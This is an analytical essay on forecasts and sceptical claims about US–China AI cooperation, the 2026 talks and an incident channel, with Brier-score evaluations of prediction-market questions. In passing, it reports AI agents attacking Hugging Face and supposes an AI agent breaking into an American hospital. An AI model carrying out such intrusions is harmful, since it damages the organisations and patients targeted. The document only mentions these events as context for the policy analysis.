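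Abraham and colleagues conclude that incentives will favour acceleration until the two countries can coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks. The governments now have a dialogue that might help create that knowledge, but they have no way to verify restraint, and neither has slowed down. This fits the conclusion, but the study assumes that both governments value the prize and the danger equally. It also assumes that governments set the pace of development, although American companies make many of these decisions themselves.

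RAND researchers have argued, in a separate paper on avoiding an unwanted war over AGI, that at least some cooperation would probably leave both countries better off. They think it would take deliberate diplomacy. Events in 2026 are consistent with that view, since the talks restarted only after two presidents had put AI on the agenda.

### The lead-first argument

Some people believe a rival will cooperate only when it cannot win. Abraham and colleagues' model does not cover this case because its two countries start in equal positions.

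| Premise | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A country that thinks it can win will refuse limits | Supported, since neither country has accepted any |
| One country can gain a lead so clear that its rival gives up hope | Not tested |
| The leader will then offer a deal | Not tested, with some reasons for doubt |
| The rival will accept the deal instead of waiting or attacking | Not tested |

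The first premise holds only if cooperation means agreeing to limits. The argument is wrong if "cooperates" includes talks and political commitments, because China agreed to the Lima statement, the dialogue and the incident channel when many people in Washington thought it was close behind in AI.

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to gain the clear lead in AI that the second premise requires. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how American policy came to pursue leadership in AI while also using export controls to slow China down. The controls make chips harder for Chinese companies to get, but have not produced a lead that makes Beijing give up competing. They have also given China a complaint to raise in every negotiation, so trying to gain a clear lead may delay cooperation before it makes cooperation possible.

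A clear lead may also come suddenly. In his US Senate testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked what the government would do if an AI company announced that its next model could do the work of a million top programmers. Mythos was a similar but much smaller surprise. China responded by agreeing to talks, as Aschenbrenner might have expected of a rival that feared falling behind. But the United States did not have a winning lead, and the talks concerned shared threats, not the terms on which China would stop competing.

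The third premise is that a country about to win would want to share. Aschenbrenner thought Washington would make an offer to avoid a dangerous standoff. Some Chinese observers expect Washington to turn to pressure instead once its lead is large. After Shenzhen, Bessent said that American laboratories must stay ahead, and he didn't say what lead would be large enough for Washington to stop.

Shulman and Armstrong suggested in 2011 that the leader might not need to make an offer. If early AI systems gave some powers a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe, those powers could use them to enforce safety rules on everyone and "go slow" afterwards. That might make AI safer, but it would be enforcement rather than an agreement between equals, and counting it as cooperation would mean counting almost any surrender as cooperation too.

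The fourth premise is the most dangerous to get wrong. The South China Morning Post article warns that countries might sabotage each other's AGI projects for fear of being dominated. It cites "mutually assured AI malfunction", which former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and others have compared to mutually assured destruction in the Cold War. China has nuclear weapons and capable hackers, so it could respond to certain defeat in ways other than signing a deal. It might also hope that an American project would fail or that Chinese companies could copy its results.

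Washington and Beijing have to choose a policy before they can know whether any of this is true. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, divides the race to AGI into four phases: both countries are pursuing it, one is about to reach it, only one has it, and both have it. Unless current models already count as AGI, the record so far covers only the first phase, while the lead-first argument is mostly about the next two. CNAS also warns that the arrival of AGI might not be distinct or visible. If so, the two governments might disagree about who was ahead, and China could reject an offer that Washington thought China had to accept.

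### Wrong, right or not yet due

The table covers the claims specific enough to test, including the November 2023 press report that Biden and Xi would pledge to ban AI in autonomous weapons.

| Prediction | Kind | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Press report, November 2023: a pledge to ban AI in autonomous weapons at Woodside | Forecast | Wrong |
| China's State Council, September 2026: the next AI exchange in November | Official announcement | Probably wrong |
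| Musk, June 2023: China will start to regulate AI | Forecast | Right, but not about cooperation |
| Musk, July 2023: China is interested in international rules | Claim about intentions | Right at the level of a shared declaration |
| Tomasik, 2013: governments that plan decades ahead are more likely to cooperate | Conditional forecast | Condition not met |
| Grace, 2022: Washington will agree if Beijing proposes a mutual slowdown | Conditional forecast | Condition not met |
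| Aschenbrenner, June 2024: China will accept a deal once it is clear that the United States will win | Conditional forecast | Condition not met |
| "AI 2027", April 2025: a deal in July 2028 or in 2029 | Scenario | Not yet due |
| Abraham and colleagues, 2025: incentives favour racing until the two countries can coordinate | Conditional forecast | Consistent with events so far |

The two predictions that failed or probably failed were about specific events within weeks or months. Most of the others depend on a condition that neither government has met or a date that has not arrived. A deal in 2028 would prove Aschenbrenner right only if it followed a clear American lead. A deal that followed a frightening accident while China was still close behind would support the shared-danger argument instead.

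## How did predictions that they would not cooperate fare?

Most sceptics expected no treaty and no limits on AI, and by early December 2026 there were none. But sceptics made several different claims, and some were much more accurate than others.

| Claim | Record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| China will not come to the table | Wrong |
| China will sign but not mean it | Unresolved, since outsiders can hardly check any Chinese promise on AI |
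| The two governments will agree to nothing beyond words | Right so far, though a working incident channel would make it wrong |
| Competition will always come first | Too strong as worded, but right so far about limits on AI |

Some well-known sceptical texts don't predict what either government will do. In "Why AI Will Save the World" (June 2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that the greatest risk of AI was that China would come to dominate it. He recommended Ronald Reagan's strategy against the Soviet Union, "We win, they lose". Later events can't prove this recommendation wrong because it isn't a prediction.

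Others made conditional forecasts. In March 2023 an open letter asked AI labs to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, replied that a pause would simply benefit China. In "The Adolescence of Technology" (January 2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that if companies in democratic countries all stopped developing AI, authoritarian countries would keep going, and that he did not see how anyone could persuade them to stop. The labs did not pause, and companies in democratic countries have not all stopped, so neither forecast has been tested.

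### "China will not come to the table"

No prominent politician or analyst seems to have predicted under their own name that China would stay away from the Bletchley summit, though even the hosts doubted that it would attend. On 26 October 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, could not say with "100% certainty" that Chinese officials would be there, although Beijing had accepted the invitation, according to LBC's *UK will wait and see if China attends AI summit, says Sunak* (2023).

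Sunak's critics mostly argued that China should not attend the UK's AI summit. HuffPost UK's *China Invited To UK AI Summit Despite Commons Spy Row* quoted Iain Duncan Smith, a former leader of Sunak's Conservative Party, as saying that engaging with China "only makes us look weak". *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China* (Forrest and Devlin, 2023) reported that the invitation had drawn comparisons with appeasement. James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, answered that Britain could not protect the public from AI while excluding one of the leading AI countries.

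China attended the summit and endorsed the declaration. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) said that some people had told him not to invite China, that others had told him he would never get an agreement with it, and that both were wrong. The endorsement showed that a shared declaration was possible, but it could not refute the advice against inviting China, which was a judgement about whom Britain should deal with.

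China's reluctance to set a date for a second round of talks after Geneva is better evidence for this claim, but Beijing agreed to a new dialogue in May 2026. By then the leading sceptics were making a different argument. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the Beijing summit, McGuire argued that the Chinese government had long sought a dialogue on AI safety because it sees talks as a way to get the American technology it needs to catch up.

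### "China will sign but not mean it"

Liz Truss, Rishi Sunak's predecessor, asked him to withdraw China's invitation to the AI summit. HuffPost UK's *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit* quotes her letter, in which she wrote that nobody reasonable expected China "to abide by anything agreed" there, given its attitude to international law.

It is hard to say whether she was right, because the declaration committed countries to so little. China attended the next summit, met the Americans in Geneva and later set up a counterpart to the foreign AI safety institutes, which is roughly what it had promised. A government with no intention of limiting its AI could have done all of this. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons is more definite, but nobody outside the Chinese government can check whether China is complying.

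Outsiders can check whether trade promises are kept. By November 2026 China was on track to meet its soybean pledge for the year, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), but it had made only a fraction of the other farm purchases it had promised. Its rare-earth shipments were far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, said the Chinese had learned not to fulfil their side of a promise all at once: "They'll do it step by step." Holding something back gives Beijing leverage if Washington turns tougher. Slow delivery supports the sceptics' case, but it is a bargaining method and doesn't show that China never meant to deliver.

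The Geneva talks are the main evidence about AI specifically. Seth Center, who helped lead the American delegation, said in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that his side took the presidents' mandate seriously while the Chinese "decided to play for geopolitical advantage". Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* offers a less hostile interpretation: China saw the AI talks, like earlier climate talks, partly as a way to steady the whole relationship. That motive would explain the complaints about chips.

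McGuire doubts that better talks would change China's attitude. He points out that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and that some believe Soviet concessions to the United States contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. He expects Beijing to see any limit on its AI in the same way.

Center is somewhat less pessimistic. In September 2026 he said that, since Geneva, more Chinese researchers had come to take the risks seriously, China had become more confident because it had several capable models, and its leaders were speaking more openly about safety. But he warned that, judging by the past, China would have little interest in anything beyond a competitive advantage.

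In Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer, who leads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium, argues that China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. She also thinks China's handling of COVID-19 suggests that after a major AI security incident it would close itself off instead of sharing what had happened. The incident channel could test this. If a Chinese agent broke into an American hospital and Beijing promptly and accurately notified Washington, that would be evidence against her view and Truss's.

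### "Nothing beyond words"

Shared declarations, official talks and political commitments are all words, so they don't disprove this claim. The first thing to disprove it would be a working incident channel. The channel had not started to work by mid-November, according to several people quoted in Daily Sabah's *Chip tensions loom over Trump-Xi summit amid AI safety push*, who did not explain the delay. In the meantime, the two governments relied largely on direct contact between senior officials.

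Several analysts predicted that a more ambitious deal would not happen. Harding (2026) wrote in *Predictability Without Breakthrough*, published in June by the conservative Heritage Foundation, that "grand bargains" were probably off the table and that both countries would maintain a truce while competing. His list of the Beijing summit's results leaves out the AI dialogue. Kyle Chan of Brookings, who favours talks, said in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Doubt about a treaty is therefore common on both sides of the debate over talks.

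The predictions that the two countries would not cooperate have all been right so far, but that is weak evidence that the people who made them understand the situation better than others. Suppose one forecaster gave a treaty a 3% chance each year from late 2023, and another gave it 10%. The first forecast implies a 91% chance of three years without a treaty (0.97³), and the second implies a 73% chance (0.9³). Someone who trusted the two forecasters equally at the start should now give the first a 56% chance of being the better guide. If the second had said 30% a year, that 56% would rise to 73%. The lack of a treaty is therefore strong evidence only against very optimistic forecasts.

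McGuire's forecast is easier to prove wrong because he says why agreement will fail and what would change that. He considers an effective agreement on AI safety "unattainable" as long as China believes that it can catch up in AI and does not fear American reprisals for cheating. He put China eight months behind the United States in spring 2026. He thinks tighter export controls could widen the gap to 18 or 24 months, at which point Beijing would want limits on American AI and be afraid to break its own promises.

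He also claims, more narrowly, that the nuclear commitment in Lima was probably "a class of one", because there is no other military capability for which the two governments would willingly give up the advantages of AI. Scott Bessent's account of the Shenzhen summit is the closest thing to a counterexample. McGuire was wrong within months if the presidents agreed to involve humans in every military decision that AI makes, but his claim stands if they agreed only that a human should launch major operations, because that would give up almost nothing. China has not confirmed either version of the agreement.

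In the autumn, McGuire said the results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship could produce. Nothing both governments have confirmed since then goes further, but only ten weeks have passed.

### "Competition will always come first"

McGuire's own complaints are evidence against the strongest version of this claim, that competition always comes first. In NOTUS's *What will be the main long-term impact of the Trump-Xi summit*, he wrote in May 2026 that the United States had imposed no new export controls on China since Beijing restricted rare earths in October 2025, and had even loosened some. Trump wanted to preserve the truce, partly because China could cut off minerals that American industry needs.

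Bessent spent months pushing for tighter chip rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). Trump's courtship of Xi and advisers who opposed a commercial fight slowed him down. He got his way only hours before Trump's delegation left for Asia in November.

The presidents still met on the day the new rule took effect. Before the summit, Bo Zhengyuan of the consultancy Plenum told Daily Sabah that neither side had an interest in letting the chip dispute spoil it. The two governments have competed and held talks at the same time, and each has at times held back on one to protect the other.

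The narrower claim that neither government will give up an advantage in AI for safety has held up. At the September summit, Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to ChinaTechNews. The same month, Amodei called on American labs to pace their development of frontier AI. Washington and Beijing both rejected the idea, according to the Trivium podcast. China Daily, a state newspaper, called it a "self-serving bid for profit".

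Beijing's answer fits Amodei's January forecast that China would keep going, but it does not really test that forecast, because the United States had not slowed down or offered to.

### How often did Washington decline?

The sceptics mostly expected China to be the one that refused, and during Biden's presidency they were right. In those years China declined two of the main multilateral texts on AI that the United States endorsed (the ministers' statement in Seoul and the Blueprint for Action on military AI), while the United States endorsed every main text that China did.

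The pattern reversed after Trump returned to office. The United States refused to sign the Paris statement and voted against appointing the members of the UN's scientific panel, while China supported both. Neither country endorsed the text on military AI in A Coruña.

The bilateral record is similar. Biden's officials asked for a second round of talks and China didn't hurry, but in 2025 Trump's team showed no interest. In September 2026 Xi called at the White House for safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, The Business Times reported in *'Under human control'* (2026). Roytburg reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) that American officials were discussing guardrails with the Chinese even as Trump rejected them in public.

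These counts exaggerate China's willingness in some ways. The Seoul ministers' statement, which China declined, was far more specific about catastrophic risk than anything the United States declined. Xi can also call for human control of AI without giving anything up. Center suggested that Beijing might see American safety worries as a chance to let the United States "wrestle with the dilemmas of AI" while Chinese companies sell their models around the world.

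Anyone who predicted only Chinese refusals missed much of what happened. It is risky to generalise from so few cases, but the change of US president would have been a better guide to who would decline than any fixed view of China.

### Is talking a first stage or a substitute?

The sceptics still have a strong case after the agreements of 2026. No written text from Shenzhen includes the understanding on military AI, neither government can verify the other's promises, and Washington tightened its chip rules the same week. Kuo Yu-jen of National Sun Yat-sen University in Taiwan said that the three summits had achieved Xi's goal, "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". If he is right, China benefits from the dialogue even if it produces nothing, because each round gives Washington a reason to put off harsher measures. Washington imposed the November rule anyway, which is some evidence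 against this.

People who favour the talks accept most of these facts but don't think they show failure. Kelly and colleagues argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before the first AI crisis. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the short-term "low-hanging fruit" was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do within its own system to reduce them. Melanie Sisson expected no major breakthrough in November but thought even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones.

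Both camps can cite the Cold War. McGuire writes that US–Soviet nuclear talks produced nothing of substance until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and that a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests followed within nine months. He argues that because China never had such a scare, its leaders lack the sense of responsibility that the crisis gave American and Soviet leaders.

This slightly overstates the case, because both countries had already signed the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which banned nuclear explosions in Antarctica. Test-ban negotiators had also been meeting in Geneva since 1958, so when the crisis made the leaders want a deal, the diplomats already had years of drafts and knew where the other side stood. Those earlier talks had looked like a failure, but they probably helped the two sides move quickly. That is the best historical argument for an AI dialogue that produces little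 at first.

In July 2026 Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, writing for Brookings, criticised McGuire over what the new dialogue should aim for. They said his goal was agreements that would constrain China's AI development and place "modest constraints" on American AI. McGuire's article uses the first phrase for agreements that China was unlikely to accept, and the second for what Beijing might want if it fell far behind. He presented neither as a goal for these talks, and wrote that Trump should not seek an AI safety agreement in Beijing at all, only create the conditions for a later one.

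They agree on more than the exchange suggests. McGuire, MacCarthy and Schonander all want narrow talks on safety that leave out export controls. They disagree about what happens around the talks and after them:

- McGuire wants "maximum pressure" outside the talks, so that China eventually negotiates from weakness. He told Politico that a larger lead would let the United States develop the AI rules it thinks best and then push China to adopt them, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*.
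- MacCarthy and Schonander don't want a negotiation. They propose that experts from both governments regularly compare how they test models and reduce risks, and that neither side make its own precautions depend on the other's. They would not press China to restrict its open-source models, because Beijing would see that as an attempt to hold it back.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls the second approach "parallel" action. It needs no verification, because each government does only what already serves its own interests. For example, if an American lab tests whether its model can help make a biological weapon and fixes the problems it finds, it protects Americans whether or not Chinese labs do the same. If it also explains its test to the Chinese, it may protect Americans from Chinese models too.

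Parallel action does not solve the race dilemma, because a government that would slow down only if its rival did gains little from hearing how the rival tests its models. MacCarthy and Schonander accept this, since they think the two countries should not aim for a binding treaty or even for shared norms. They and McGuire could therefore both predict a long dialogue without limits on AI. McGuire would count that as a failure to reach an effective agreement, while MacCarthy and Schonander would count it as a success if both countries' models became safer.

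The incident channel goes a little beyond parallel action because each government would depend on the other to use it. In July MacCarthy and Schonander thought Paul Triolo's idea of a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines was too ambitious for the next phase, though they allowed that the two governments might promise to contact each other when something urgent happened. Two months later the presidents agreed on a channel but not on red lines.

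If the channel stays closed, the cause could be bad faith, as McGuire argues, or fragmented bureaucracies on both sides. Asia Society blames the bureaucracies, which it says leave an agreement between leaders as "a channel rather than a process". If both governments gave the job to capable technical agencies and Beijing still sent nobody who could discuss models, McGuire's explanation would look more likely. If the talks became productive while China was still eight months behind, his condition for an agreement would look mistaken.

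The November chip rule could test his theory from the other direction, because it closes a loophole he named, Chinese companies' remote access to American chips. Under his theory, a wider American lead should eventually make Beijing more willing to accept limits. If Beijing instead walked out of the AI dialogue in protest, Washington would lose the talks he wanted to combine with the pressure.

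## What probabilities did forecasters give, and how do they score?

Most of the predictions in the last two sections came without probabilities, so they can't be scored precisely. Forecasting platforms do collect probabilities, and at least two have asked about US–China agreements on AI. But their questions were mostly about treaties and limits, while the two governments were agreeing to talks and an incident channel.

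### One treaty, two wordings

Metaculus has two nearly identical questions. *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* asks whether the United States and China will *sign* such a treaty before a given year. *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* asks whether they will be *party* to one. The table shows the community forecast (the combined probability of everyone who answered) at different times. The last two rows both come from Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*.

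| Date | Wording | Before 2030 | Before 2035 | Before 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Party to | 20% | 30% | 37% |
| January 2025 | Signed by | 35% | 59% | 71% |
| July 2025 | Party to | 19% | 30% | 40% |
| August–October 2025 | Party to | 16% | 25% | – |
| August–October 2025 | Signed by | 26% | 40% | 50% |

Both questions drew few forecasters. The "signed by" question had only 19 in January 2025, and by the autumn the two questions had 26 and 22.

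The gap between the two forecasts may be reasonable, because a government can sign a treaty without becoming party to it. Becoming party usually requires ratification, which in the United States normally takes a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The United States and China both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and neither has ratified it. An AI treaty that both countries signed but did not ratify would count for the question about signing but not for the one about becoming party.

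The later forecasts imply that about six in ten signed treaties would also be ratified in time, both for 2030 (16% divided by 26%) and for 2035 (25% divided by 40%). If slow ratification explained the gap between signing and ratification, the share should be higher for 2035, because a treaty signed in 2028 or 2029 would have several more years to get through the Senate. Forecasters may have thought that the Senate would either ratify a treaty quickly or never do so. It seems at least as likely that the questions attracted different people, some of whom gave little thought to ratification.

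In the winter of 2024–25, forecasters gave a US–China AI treaty by 2030 a 35% chance or about a 20% chance, depending on how the question was worded. That gap of about 15 points was much larger than the change in the "party to" forecast over time, which fell by four points from October 2024 to the following autumn.

Some of that fall was due to the passage of time. If a treaty is equally likely every year, the chance of one before 2030 shrinks as 2030 approaches. A forecaster who said 35% in January 2025 and learned nothing afterwards should have said about 31% by September. The "signed by" forecast fell further, to 26%, probably because the forecasters had become more pessimistic or because more pessimistic ones had joined.

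### How the Brier score works

The Brier score for a yes-or-no question is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast and *o* the outcome (1 or 0). Lower scores are better, from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for complete certainty in the wrong outcome. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

The score rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability *q* but reports *p*. The expected score is:

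*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The second term on the right doesn't depend on the report, and the first is smallest when *p* equals *q*. So a forecaster who believes a treaty has a 20% chance should report 20%. Reporting 35% to sound hopeful would add 0.15², or 0.0225, to the expected score.

Only the part of the treaty questions about 1 January 2025 has come due so far. Forecasters gave a treaty a 1% chance, and there was none, so they scored 0.0001. This near-perfect score required little skill, because the "party to" question opened on 12 March 2024, which left the two governments less than ten months to negotiate and ratify a treaty. A forecast of 5% would have scored 0.0025, and someone who gives every proposed treaty a 0% chance would have scored a perfect 0.

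Metaculus's own scores support this. The site gives the crowd a baseline score of 98.2 on the 2025 part of the "party to" question, on a scale where a 50% forecast gets 0 and certainty about the correct answer gets 100. The crowd's peer score, which compares its forecast with those of individual forecasters, was only 1.0 because nearly everyone had said no. A score of 1.0 means the crowd gave the correct answer a probability about 1% higher than a typical participant did, for example 99% instead of 98%.

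The 2030 parts will be more informative because forecasters were less sure. The table shows the possible scores for the January 2025 forecast on signing and the July 2025 forecast on being party to a treaty.

| Position on 1 January 2030 | "Signed by", 35% | "Party to", 19% |
|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Both have signed, but not both have ratified | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| Both have signed and ratified | 0.42 | 0.66 |

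Even these scores will be weak evidence about who understood the situation better, because nobody can learn the true chance of a signature from a single outcome. If that chance was 35%, there would still be no treaty 65% of the time, and a forecast of 35% would then score worse than one of 19%. On average, the 35% forecast scores better only if the true chance is above 27%, halfway between the two.

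The gap between the twin questions is useful before we know what happens in 2030. Two small crowds gave quite different answers to questions that most readers would consider the same, so either number could easily be wrong by ten points or more. A forecast that moves from 20% to 16% over a year is therefore weak evidence that anything has changed.

### Odds of a limit

Metaculus also has a question on whether the US and China will agree before 2029 to limit frontier AI development, the outcome that most people who worry about AI risk care about. In June 2026, a month after Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to hold AI talks, 144 forecasters put the chance at 9%, according to Metaculus' *US restricts compute before 2026?*. That is many more forecasters than either treaty question had, and most of them evidently did not see the talks as a sign that limits were near.

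Manifold is a prediction market where people bet play money. A "yes" share pays out if the event happens, so its price can be read as a probability. Manifold's *AI singularity props* includes an option on at least the United States and China signing an agreement before 2027 to restrict frontier AI research because of extinction risks. The option stood at 9% on 7 March 2026 and 6% on 10 March. A moratorium before 2034 stood at 23% on Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development*, which had nine traders that month. To count, the moratorium must halt training or deployment of systems beyond some threshold, with serious enforcement.

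These forecasts have different deadlines, so the table converts each into the constant yearly chance that gives the same total chance by its deadline. For example, a 9% chance over two and a half years is equivalent to about 4% a year.

| Event | Date of forecast | Total chance | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty signed by both before 2030 (Metaculus) | January 2025 | 35% | 8% |
| Both party to a treaty before 2030 (Metaculus) | July 2025 | 19% | 5% |
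| Agreement to limit frontier AI before 2029 (Metaculus) | June 2026 | 9% | 4% |
| Agreement to restrict frontier research before 2027 (Manifold) | 7 March 2026 | 9% | 11% |
| Enforced moratorium before 2034 (Manifold) | March 2026 | 23% | 3% |

The 11% looks too high. The Manifold option is stricter than the Metaculus question about limits, since it requires a signature and a particular motive, but its price implies nearly three times the yearly chance. Manifold's prices can stay too high for unlikely events because traders earn little by correcting them. A trader who buys "no" at 91 in March earns 9 for tying up the money until the end of the year. Unless Trump and Xi sign an agreement in December that meets the option's terms, it will resolve no, and the March prices will have scored 0.008 and 0.004.

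The other forecasts in the table range from 3% to 8% a year. A yearly chance of 4% implies about a 34% chance of an agreement within ten years, so even the more pessimistic forecasters thought limits were possible, though unlikely in any particular year. Kyle Chan holds roughly the same view of an AI arms control treaty, though he gave no number.

The lead-first argument holds that China will accept limits once it can't win. Metaculus forecasters also estimated the American lead, which they expected to be between 1.9 and 2.3 months on 1 January 2027, depending on the measure. McGuire put the lead at eight months in spring 2026 and thought that Beijing would negotiate seriously when it reached 18 to 24. The two estimates may measure different things, since public tests reveal little about chips or about models that companies keep to themselves. But if the 49 people who answered are even roughly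 right, the lead will be far short of McGuire's threshold.

Only one conditional forecast about a treaty has come due. Metaculus' *US TikTok ban or forced sale?* asked for the probability of a US–China AI treaty if the United States banned TikTok or forced its sale, and if it did not. The 11 forecasters gave 1% and 5%, respectively. The condition came true, so Metaculus scored the 1%, which was right, and annulled the 5%. The difference implied that a fight over one Chinese company would make a treaty less likely, but the outcome can't test that.

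### Would the agreements of 2026 count?

The 2026 agreements would not satisfy any of these questions. The incident channel is a political commitment, not a treaty, and it covers what the governments tell each other after something goes wrong rather than controlling AI development. Even if exchanging incident reports counted as monitoring AI development, which the Metaculus headlines also mention, the channel would still not qualify as a treaty because it isn't legally binding. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons isn't legally binding either, and it restricts how a government uses AI, not how anyone develops it.

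The question about limits before 2029 could be harder to settle because its headline uses the word "agreement" rather than "treaty". Trump announced "joint guardrails" in Shenzhen, which some people would call limits, but neither government has published any, so the answer is still no. If the dialogue produced a joint promise to test the most capable models before release, a company whose model failed would have to delay it. That would limit deployment but arguably not development.

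The Manifold market *US-China Track 1 AI dialogue commits to shared AI safety benchmark* is about whether the official dialogue will produce a joint commitment to a shared way of testing AI by the end of 2027. An automated system that turns research papers into forecasting questions wrote the question in April 2026. The market showed 25%, but nobody had traded, so this was presumably the opening price. The accompanying rationale gave 7%. If there is no such commitment, 25% will score 0.06 and 7% will score 0.005.

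The criteria are unusually detailed, and the September texts would meet some of them. The two governments can publish either a single document or nearly identical statements within 24 hours of each other, and the White House and China's State Council published their statements on consecutive days. But the texts must also commit both countries to a specific, named set of tests, or to developing one together from a named method or stated thresholds. The September texts don't mention testing. Bessent's plan to exchange best practices would not count, nor would an agreement to recognise each other's separate tests.

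The market may also list the wrong officials. It requires endorsement by cabinet-level officials or their deputies, and its examples are the American secretaries of state and commerce, the national security adviser, the Chinese foreign and industry ministers, and the head of the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. However, the Treasury secretary and a Chinese vice premier lead the dialogue. If Bessent and He Lifeng signed a shared benchmark, traders could argue about whether the examples were a complete list. The question's background section is also unreliable, since it describes the official dialogue in April 2026 as having been through "periods of suspension and resumption", although no second round had taken place.

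Another Manifold market was on whether there would be an international treaty or agreement centred on AI in 2026. Its outcome could depend heavily on a ruling that few people read. The market's creator ruled that the text had to be legally binding and have at least three signatories, and that the Bletchley and Seoul declarations did not count (Manifold). This excludes everything the United States and China have agreed on AI since 2023. It would also exclude a binding treaty between only the two of them, which would be a much greater achievement than most agreements with three signatories.

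A headline about US–China partnership may not concern AI risk. One Manifold market on whether the two countries would become AI partners in 2026 resolves yes if Washington lifts its controls on the best AI chips, or if major American and Chinese organisations announce plans to develop a frontier model together. An automated trader bet against it at 19%. The licences for Nvidia's H200 would not be enough, because that chip is no longer among the most advanced. Announcing a joint frontier model would be enough for a yes, though such a model could make AI more dangerous.

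### The questions nobody asked

The two governments' agreements were at the lower levels of the scale of commitment, while most questions on the forecasting platforms were about the top. The two near-identical Metaculus questions are about a treaty, and the Manifold question is about a moratorium, which is close to verified limits. The benchmark market covers a very specific bilateral political commitment. No question seems to have covered whether official talks would resume, whether the presidents would promise human control over nuclear weapons, or whether they would set up an incident channel and use it.

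The automated rationale for the benchmark market comes closest. It put the odds of "some bilateral AI readout or vague safety language" materially higher than 7%, but gave no figure.

These would have been better tests of skill than the 2025 treaty question. Suppose a platform had asked in January 2026, when the answer was far from obvious, whether American and Chinese officials would hold talks on AI before the end of the year. The talks took place in September, so a forecaster who had said 20% would have scored 0.64 and one who had said 70% would have scored 0.09. That difference of 0.55 is more than 200 times the difference between the scores for 1% and 5% on the 2025 treaty question.

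The RAND Forecasting Initiative, a crowd-forecasting site that has since closed, doesn't seem to have asked about official AI talks either, but it did ask about competition. Its question *Will the United States government implement new or expanded export controls* covered new controls explicitly aimed at frontier AI development, taking effect between November 2025 and the end of July 2026. The chip rule that took effect on the day of the Shenzhen summit came more than three months too late to count.

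RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What percentage of U.S. AI publications will have a Chinese co-author* (2020) tested how well a crowd could predict ties between the two countries in AI. It offered five ranges for 2021. The 106 forecasters gave 75% to the three ranges above 17%, and only 21% to the correct range, 15% to 17%. For a question with several answers, the Brier score adds up the squared differences between forecast and outcome for each answer, so it runs from 0 (best) to 2. The crowd scored 0.89, slightly worse than the 0.80 they would have scored by giving each range 20%. They were wrong by only one range, but they had overestimated how closely American and Chinese researchers would work together. This was a single question, and co-authorship is very different from diplomacy.

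Forecasters gave higher probabilities to cooperation that didn't depend on both governments. In July 2026, 86 people on Metaculus' *Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety* gave a 35% chance that at least three G7 members would join such an organisation before 2029. China isn't in the G7, and the other six members could meet that threshold without the United States. Participants said American opposition could prevent such a body and an AI disaster could prompt one.

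Metaculus' professional forecasters made a similar point about disasters after a two-day workshop with outside experts. They thought meaningful American policy action on AI before 2027 was unlikely, but more likely if an AI incident occurred first (Metaculus). The US and China agreed on a channel two months after AI agents attacked Hugging Face, which fits the view that an incident would make action more likely, if a promise to China counts as American policy. The forecasters' claim was only about the United States, though.

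A question about the incident channel would still be worth asking, because the answer is uncertain and could come soon. But "Will the US–China AI incident channel be operating by 1 July 2027?" fails Metaculus' clairvoyant test, since "operating" could mean an announced telephone number, a successful trial message or a report of a real incident. The two governments might also use the channel secretly, in which case the question would resolve no even though the channel worked. A better version would ask whether both governments will have publicly confirmed by that date that they have exchanged at least one message through it, including trial messages. This would still miss secret use, but forecasters could allow for that in their probabilities.
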